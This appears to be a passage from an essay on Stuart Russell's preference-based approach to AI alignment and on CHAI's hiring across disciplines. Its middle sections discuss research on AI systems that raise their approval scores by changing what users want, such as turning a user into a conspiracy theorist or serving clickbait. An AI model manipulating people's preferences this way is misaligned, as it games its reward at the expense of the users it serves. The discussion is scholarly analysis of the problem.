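In an interview on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), Russell accepts that such readings are logically possible but says they don't worry him. He imagines that the chess champion Garry Kasparov wanted to lose every game but was so irrational that he kept playing the best move. Russell thinks this reading makes the word "preference" meaningless. If a player resigned every time he could checkmate in one move, nobody could sensibly say that he wanted to win. Observers can start with such obvious cases and move on to less obvious ones, as long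 as they assume that people generally make the obvious choice when there is one, which Russell calls minimal rationality.

This is a good reason to reject the reversed reading, but it doesn't contradict the theorem. Minimal rationality is what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a belief about what counts as sensible behavior that a machine cannot get from observation alone. The assumption is also least useful in the hardest cases, such as a smoker who says they want to quit but makes an apparently obvious choice every time they light a cigarette.

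### The cold-water experiment

Russell wants psychologists to explain how preferences lead to behavior. They can study how far ahead people plan, how anger affects their choices and which options they consider. Russell writes that while he is typing a sentence, it never occurs to him to stop and take an online rap course. A machine shouldn't infer that he considered the course and rejected it.

But psychologists can't call a choice a mistake without some standard for what the person should have chosen, and people disagree about those standards. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which participants disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

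A well-known experiment by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman shows how hard such judgments can be. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), 32 male students held a hand in painfully cold water on two occasions. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14°C for 60 seconds. The long trial began with the same 60 seconds and continued for another 30 while the water warmed to about 15°C, which most still found unpleasant. The researchers varied the order of the trials, then told the students to choose one to repeat. Of the 32 students, 22 (69 percent) chose the long trial. In a second version of the experiment, 24 of 37 people did the same.

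The researchers proposed that people judge a past experience mainly by its worst and last moments, and pay little attention to how long it lasted. The results fit this account. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell clearly as the water warmed, 17 chose the long trial, while the other 11 students split almost evenly.

Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake because adding pain to the end of an experience can't make it better. None of the students mentioned any benefit that made the extra pain worthwhile. The researchers also believe that anyone offered a towel after 60 seconds would have taken it, but they didn't test this.

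Russell doubts that the choice has to be a mistake. People don't have to value an experience by adding up its moments. Someone could prefer five moments with pleasures of 0, 0, 40, 0 and 0 to five moments with pleasures of 10 each, even though the second set adds up to more. He also suggests that people may care about the memories they will have, since a single happy day can sustain someone through years of drudgery.

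Russell's general point is right, but the students' own answers support Kahneman in this case. On average, they said the long trial caused less discomfort overall, although it included everything in the short trial and more. Many therefore seem to have chosen based on a false belief. A machine that recorded only their choices, without also asking what they believed, would have missed this.

Even then, it would be unclear what the machine should do. Kahneman and colleagues describe a doctor who could add a period of milder pain to the end of a painful procedure so that the patient remembers it as less unpleasant. Few patients would agree to this in advance, but most who had experienced both versions would probably choose the longer one. The researchers concede that there may be no simple answer to which preference should count.

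### Whose preferences count when a person changes?

The same conflict can arise between a person's earlier and later preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024), which Russell co-wrote, gives the example of Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Russell raises a more serious example from medicine, where people often change their minds about end-of-life care once they are seriously ill.

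In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew treats a person's past, present and future selves rather like members of a group, and proposes that people decide by taking a weighted average of what those selves value. This has some of the same difficulties as adding up different people's preferences, including how to set the weights and compare the scales. A machine adds another difficulty because its actions help determine which future selves will exist. If those selves' values count, the machine can gain approval by changing the person into someone who approves of what it did.

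Russell proposes that machines learn people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about how their own preferences may change. Many people would welcome changes that came from traveling, joining a lively intellectual community or thinking hard alone. Russell calls such processes preference-neutral, because nobody expects them to push a person in any particular direction. But he admits that some people would strongly disagree. Parents who want their daughter to keep their religion may not consider travel and open debate neutral. Meta-preferences can presumably change too, so a machine could influence them.

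### Machines that make people easier to please

A machine that scores itself by how satisfied people are can improve its score by giving people more of what they want or by changing what they want. Russell does not think designers can solve this problem by forbidding all influence, because any useful machine changes people's experiences and therefore their preferences.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with Bob, who does not want his AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. He scores the first exposure at −100 and, once converted, each later one at +100, so the total after *n* exposures is 100(*n* − 2). A system that maximizes this total will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

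The paper proves a more general result about a person with two possible outlooks and a machine that can permanently move the person from one to the other. A machine that plans far enough ahead will always make the move if it can earn a higher long-run average score after the move than without it.

Making a system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably prevent this. A system that considers only the next click may learn to show clickbait, which works at first but erodes the user's trust. Judging everything by a person's original wishes can also go wrong. In an example adapted from Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that served only his original wish would push him into poetry and keep him there.

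Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives:

| What the machine maximizes or requires | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment, by the person's outlook at the time | Rewards turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Satisfaction by the person's final outlook | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Satisfaction by the person's original outlook | Can lock in old views or trap Derek in poetry |
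| Satisfaction by the outlooks the person would have had without the machine | Cannot help people improve on that course, and can still trap Derek |
| Satisfaction at each moment, with no influence on the person's outlook | Often leaves the machine nothing useful to do |
| Satisfaction at the next step only | Allows clickbait and limits what the machine can do |
| Satisfaction by one "correct" outlook | Someone must decide which outlook is correct |
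| A result no worse than inaction by every possible outlook | Often permits only inaction |

RLHF, the training method based on human ratings, resembles the second row, because raters judge an answer only after reading it.

These deliberately simple examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would in practice. They still expose a limit in Russell's design. He relies on uncertainty about preferences to keep machines safe, but Carroll and colleagues assume that the machine already has full information about every preference a person could have and how its actions would change them. Even that information doesn't settle which preferences the machine should serve. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

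### Do social media feeds change what people want?

Russell's main evidence that machines already manipulate preferences is social media, where he thinks click-maximizing algorithms push users toward extremes because extreme users are more predictable. The theorem about the two outlooks makes this plausible for algorithms that plan far ahead, but it doesn't show that any real feed has done it. Quanta Magazine describes a researcher who watched footage of Donald Trump's rallies and then found YouTube offering her white supremacist videos. Anecdotes like this show what the feed recommended, but not whether the recommendations changed anyone's preferences.

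Field experiments give mixed support. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers found no significant change in their political attitudes or polarization.

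That result could mean that the algorithms have little effect, or that three months away from them does not undo their effect. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, tested switching between the chronological and algorithmic feeds in both directions, in a seven-week experiment in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed moved toward conservative positions on several issues, but those who switched to the chronological feed didn't move back. The researchers attribute this to the algorithm having led people to follow conservative activists, whom they continued to follow after switching it off. Neither switch significantly changed hostility between supporters of different parties.

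Russell is therefore right that feeds can change political views, and that the change can outlast the algorithm. The experiments do not support his more specific claim that algorithms drive people to whichever extreme makes them predictable. On X, views shifted in one direction, and neither study tested whether users became easier to predict.

### Are preferences the wrong target?

All of this assumes that a machine should be trying to satisfy preferences in the first place. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject that assumption. Some of this criticism comes from close to Russell, since Micah Carroll, the lead author of the study with Bob and Derek, was a student at CHAI. The paper attributes four theses to what it calls the preferentist approach:

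1. People act roughly as if they were maximizing the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility function can represent.
2. Rational agents maximize expected utility, and designers should build and analyze AI systems by that standard.
3. An AI system serves one person well by satisfying that person's preferences.
4. It serves several people well by satisfying their combined preferences.

Russell does not defend the first as a description of human behavior, but the third and fourth are close to his first principle.

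Tan and colleagues object that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. Suppose someone turns down a better-paid job because leaving would be disloyal to a sick colleague. If the colleague recovers, a machine that recorded only the ranking of the two jobs can't predict whether the person would now choose differently. Utility theory also doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable or what to do when a person's preferences change.

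Their alternative is to hold each AI system to standards that suit its social role, and to have the people it affects negotiate those standards. A general-purpose assistant would aim to be a good assistant, and a specialized system would follow criteria for its task. This would help in Bob's case, because a good news service shouldn't turn its readers into conspiracy theorists, even if they would later be grateful. OpenAI's Model Spec already resembles a standard for a role, though not a negotiated one.

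But role standards do not entirely avoid the earlier problems. Someone still has to decide what a good assistant does when Alice asks for fast food. If designers want a machine to learn the standard from examples of good conduct, they need assumptions about which examples contain mistakes.

Two papers that first appeared in December 2025 focus on incomplete preferences. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider a person who must choose between options they cannot compare. Such a person may pick at random, and if they do this twice with even odds, they will contradict themselves half the time. The researchers prove that this person will look irrational to the machine, even if their thinking is clear. This matters for safety because a machine has less reason to defer to someone who seems to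 make many mistakes. They conclude that machines must be able to represent incomplete preferences, which in practice would mean letting human raters say that they can't compare two answers.

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that this only postpones the problem. The paper draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If he was right, no single utility function can represent them all. A machine could instead keep a list of options that no other option beats on every value, but it eventually has to choose one. Spizzirri says it must then weigh the values after all, choose arbitrarily, or ask a human every time, which would be impractical.

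The last two options are less damaging than Spizzirri suggests. People often choose arbitrarily between careers or holidays they can't rank, and we don't usually think they have acted badly. An assistant could do the same when little is at stake and ask when the decision is important. However, a content moderator that must balance free expression against safety thousands of times a day can't ask about every case, and if it chose arbitrarily, it would treat similar people differently.

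Russell's best reply to these critics is that preferences, as he broadly defines them, already include norms and values. He asks people to imagine choosing between two films of lives they might lead. Someone who values loyalty will prefer the life in which they are loyal, and someone who cares about others will prefer one in which others do well. He also does not want to give every machine the same values. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he says that no one he knows in alignment believes in "a single universal set of human 'values'".

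Russell counts almost anything that matters to someone as a preference. This answers the charge that preferences are too shallow to include what people value, but it also makes his claim harder to test, and it doesn't help a machine decide which preferences are acceptable. Russell also assumes that a viewer of the two films would either prefer one or be indifferent, which leaves out anyone who cannot rank them. He says the answer depends on who the viewer is now. Derek would choose the poet's life if he watched the films today, but he would disagree with that choice once he was living it.

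## Recruitment and collaboration at the Center for Human-Compatible AI

Russell has been able to act on his own advice since he founded CHAI in 2016. The center accepts his argument in its mission statement. According to CHAI's *About*, the work "inevitably includes elements from the social sciences" because the meaning of "beneficial" depends on properties of humans. This could mean that CHAI employs economists and philosophers, or that its computer scientists borrow from those fields themselves.

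### Whom CHAI asks for

In November 2025, CHAI's *Work With Us* listed economics, cognitive psychology and neuroscience among the core fields for research collaborators, along with computer science, mathematics and statistics. CHAI added that it "may also be interested" in moral philosophy, sociology, political science, law and other fields with formal or semiformal theories of human values.

This order is odd, because Russell looks to moral philosophers for help with how a machine should act for several people at once. The reference to formal theories suggests a reason. Unlike many moral philosophers, economists and cognitive psychologists often write their theories as mathematical models, which a programmer can build into an assistance game.

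The requirements for paid research posts are narrower. CHAI's research fellowship is a two-year postdoctoral position with a possible third year. Applicants need a doctorate in a technical discipline, which CHAI defines as computer science, statistics, mathematics or theoretical economics. As written, this requirement excludes psychologists and philosophers, although CHAI counts cognitive psychology as a core field. Yet the suggested topics include the structure of human preferences and the foundations for acting on behalf of many people.

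A technical requirement is defensible, since someone who couldn't follow a proof about assistance games would struggle to improve one. But it favors people already comfortable with mathematical models of human behavior, and few of them are likely to question whether a payoff function describes a person well.

### Who has joined

Russell started CHAI with seven other investigators: six computer scientists and one cognitive scientist, Tom Griffiths. *Human Compatible* came out three years later, in October 2019. Russell reports in *CHAI Progress Report* (2022) that CHAI added eight affiliates, eight graduate students and one postdoctoral researcher in the 18 months from mid-2020.

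Six of the eight affiliates worked in computer science or engineering. The others were Niko Kolodny, a moral and political philosopher at Berkeley, and Brian Christian, who wrote a popular book on AI alignment. The postdoctoral researcher, Justin Svegliato, had a doctorate in computer science. Jonathan Stray, who trained in computing and journalism, came as a visiting scholar in April 2021 to work on recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what people see online. He later took a full-time post, which Russell dates to both April and August 2022, though Russell's *Progress Report* (2023) gives only April. Noyuri Mima, a computer scientist who also works on cognitive psychology and education, and Anni Hellman, who was on sabbatical from the European Commission, arrived as visitors in August 2021.

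Two students who graduated in 2021 came from more distant disciplines. Thomas Krendl Gilbert completed a doctorate in machine ethics and epistemology, and Vael Gates completed one in neuroscience, with a focus on computational models of thought. Gates also worked with Griffiths and others on a study of how to combine preferences. According to CHAI's *Our People*, participants had to mediate between several agents who wanted different things, and the researchers tried to explain the participants' decisions with a quantitative model. The researchers hoped to establish what people consider fair, so that designers could compare a machine's behavior with it, though whether people's judgments are right remains a philosophical question.

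The table shows the mix of disciplines in CHAI's September 2026 list of people, which has some outdated entries, and in its June 2026 list of internship mentors.

| Role | Computing, engineering or AI | Other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 8 | 2 psychologists |
| Research fellows | 6 | 1 political scientist |
| Internship mentors | 10 | None |
| Affiliates | 17 | 3 philosophers, 2 psychologists, 2 legal scholars, 2 sociologists, 1 economist, 1 political scientist, 1 policy researcher, 1 author |

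Thirteen of the 30 affiliates come from outside computing, compared with three of the 17 faculty members and fellows. Affiliation is weaker evidence of collaboration than a salaried post, because affiliates need not be paid or do joint research. The list omits Richard Pettigrew, the philosopher whose work on changing preferences Russell recommends.

The social scientists in research posts mostly work on policy. Brian Judge, the political scientist, became a full-time policy fellow in May 2022 and studies how governments can regulate AI. Two research associates with backgrounds in science and technology studies have worked on making AI policy and legislation easier to follow. This work is closer to the help with AI's consequences that Russell and colleagues wanted from other disciplines in 2015 than to what he asked for in the book.

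CHAI's computer scientists have taken on many of the philosophical and economic questions themselves. Svegliato works on systems that comply with ethical theories such as utilitarianism and Kantianism. Arnaud Fickinger, lead author on the paper about misleading demonstrations, trained in AI and applied mathematics and describes his work as adding "a social choice flavor" to assistance games. Austin Tripp, an intern modeling how preferences change over time, was finishing a doctorate on machine learning for molecules. Borrowing from another field can work well for a theorem, because its assumptions are explicit. It is riskier when specialists still disagree about the assumptions, as they do about which of a person's changing preferences should count.

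### Teaching, research and workshops

Russell collaborated most directly with philosophers and economists by teaching with them. According to CHAI's announcement, he taught the course Foundations for Beneficial AI in spring 2020 with the philosophers Lara Buchak and Wesley Holliday and the economist Shachar Kariv. Russell (2020) wrote in *Progress Report* that its main subject was how to make decisions on behalf of many people. CHAI now lists both philosophers as affiliates, but not Kariv.

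In the same report, Russell said he planned to expand work with philosophers and social scientists, partly with the help of his Carnegie fellowship. The topics included comparisons between people, population size, and altruistic and sadistic preferences. He already believed that careful versions of consequentialism would logically imply Kantian principles, and so answer many objections to consequentialism. Philosophers who accept those principles for other reasons might find this approach narrow.

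Some joint research has followed. Holliday, who works on logic and voting theory, co-wrote the 2024 paper that urges developers to use social choice theory when they combine human feedback. According to CHAI, Griffiths, a psychologist, worked with Russell and three colleagues to build a machine learning model that accounts for human biases such as risk aversion. Griffiths also helped a group of students change the assistance game so that the person deliberately teaches the robot, and the robot allows for the person's imperfect rationality. These papers are better evidence of influence than the affiliate list because they concern the model of human behavior, P(action | θ), on which Russell's design depends.

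The workshops show a looser connection. In October 2022, CHAI brought 51 people to Berkeley to plan research on provably safe AI. Most of the fields represented were technical, but the participants included researchers in philosophy, law, health care and media. A separate online workshop dealt with ethical principles and governance, while the Berkeley group considered how to build systems that could apply the results. Though convenient, this division of labor fits poorly with Russell's argument, because engineers need a theory of human behavior while they are still designing the machine.

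Economists have mostly discussed AI's economic effects with CHAI, rather than human preferences. In workshops with the World Economic Forum, they joined AI researchers and science fiction writers to imagine economies transformed by AI. Russell and Caroline Jeanmaire of CHAI then wrote a report with the Oxford scholar Daniel Susskind about a future in which AI does most of what people now call work.

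Russell also became the first director of Berkeley's Kavli Center for Ethics, Science, and the Public, which opened alongside a sister center at Cambridge. The Berkeley center aims to involve the public in ethical questions about scientific discoveries, and it began with AI, neuroscience and gene editing. It is a separate partner of CHAI, so its work shows Russell's interest in ethics but is little evidence of whom CHAI hires.

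### Did Russell's argument cause the hiring?

Russell held something like his present view before he published the book. When he launched CHAI in August 2016, he said he expected to add collaborators from economics, philosophy and other social sciences. Griffiths was there from the start. Tania Lombrozo, the other psychologist on the faculty, probably also joined before the book, because her entry in CHAI's list still describes her July 2018 move to Princeton as upcoming. The early recruitment and the book may therefore both reflect that earlier view. Russell also drew on CHAI's research on Harsanyi's theorem in the book.

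There is little sign that CHAI put more philosophers, economists and psychologists in salaried posts after 2019, as it probably would have if the published argument had changed its hiring. The newest faculty members, Emma Pierson and Serina Chang, are computer scientists, although they study social questions such as inequality and public health. The number of affiliates grew from 18 in 2020 to 30 in 2026, but most of those who joined in the best-documented period were computer scientists.

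CHAI's announcements and Russell's progress reports do not explain why he or his staff chose particular people. When CHAI (2020) announced Kolodny's affiliation, it described his work on rationality and the future of humanity and his course on the ethics of data science, but gave no reason for inviting him. The closest Russell came to giving a reason was a general plan, published a month later, to work more with philosophers and social scientists.

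Practical constraints may explain much of the pattern. CHAI belongs to Berkeley's computer science department, according to its *Our Research*, and prospective doctoral students have to apply through the university's graduate programs. A philosopher who already has a university post may want an affiliation rather than a job. Of the 13 affiliates from outside computing, ten work at Berkeley, so Russell may have invited interested colleagues nearby. But these constraints do not explain why the fellowship accepts theoretical economists but excludes psychologists.

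### Other ideas about whom to involve

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, asked social scientists for a different kind of help. They wanted to train AI systems through debate, in which two systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. The method works only if judges tend to choose true answers, which depends on how well they reason and what biases they have. AI systems at the time could not debate well enough to test this, so Irving and Askell proposed using people as the debaters as well as the judge. Researchers could then change the questions, the rules or the judges' training and measure how often the judges were right.

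This work calls for people who can design experiments and recruit participants, with no background in machine learning needed. Russell wants help from psychologists too, but a center that followed Irving and Askell would hire experimental psychologists first and have less use for moral philosophers. CHAI does some work of this kind, including Gates's study, and one of its ten internship mentors, Aly Lidayan, offers projects that can include experiments with people. Irving and Askell's request is easier to act on because researchers can choose questions with known answers, while there is no known answer to how a good should be divided between Alice and Bob.

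A more basic criticism came from inside CHAI, where Gilbert was a doctoral student when he worked on *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) with Roel Dobbe and Yonatan Mintz. They argue that disputes about whether an AI system is safe are often vague in ways that mathematics alone cannot resolve, and that people need to deliberate about how developers build and use the system. CHAI summarizes the paper as a case for developing advanced AI democratically.

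Suppose a company plans to run driverless taxis in a town. Engineers can treat the residents' wishes about speed and noise as unknown quantities and estimate them. But someone has to decide who counts as a resident, what counts as harm, and how people can object once the taxis arrive. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz would want people to deliberate about these decisions, because data about preferences cannot settle them.

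Their criticism concerns CHAI's approach more than the number of philosophers on its staff, but it also implies changes to recruitment. Hiring more economists and psychologists who build formal models would not be enough. CHAI would also need sociologists, political scientists and members of the public, and would have to involve them before engineers decided what θ should represent. Russell could reply that people may still disagree after deliberating, and would then need a voting rule or another method from social choice theory. The same reply applies to Tan and colleagues, who want the people an AI system affects to negotiate its standards.

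### Prospects for researchers from other disciplines

Collaborating with CHAI is more realistic for a philosopher than getting a job there. Its three affiliated philosophers all hold professorships. Buchak and Holliday work partly on decision theory or social choice, so their research connects easily with assistance games. Kolodny's affiliation suggests that formal work is helpful but not essential.

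An economist has a better chance of a salaried position, provided they are a theorist. The fellowship accepts applicants with doctorates in theoretical economics, and its topics include mechanism design, the study of rules that give people reasons to behave in a desired way, such as reporting their preferences honestly. However, CHAI lists only one economics professor as an affiliate and none on its faculty, so there is little precedent for economists at the center.

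A psychologist will find more colleagues but can't apply for the fellowship without a degree in one of its listed fields. Doing doctoral research with an affiliated psychologist, as Gates did with Griffiths, is more promising. Griffiths and Lombrozo have moved to Princeton, so a student may now have to work with CHAI from there.

The requirements may be more flexible than they look, since CHAI created a policy post for Judge. CHAI also has a form for people who want to collaborate on research, and anyone at Berkeley can attend its weekly seminar.
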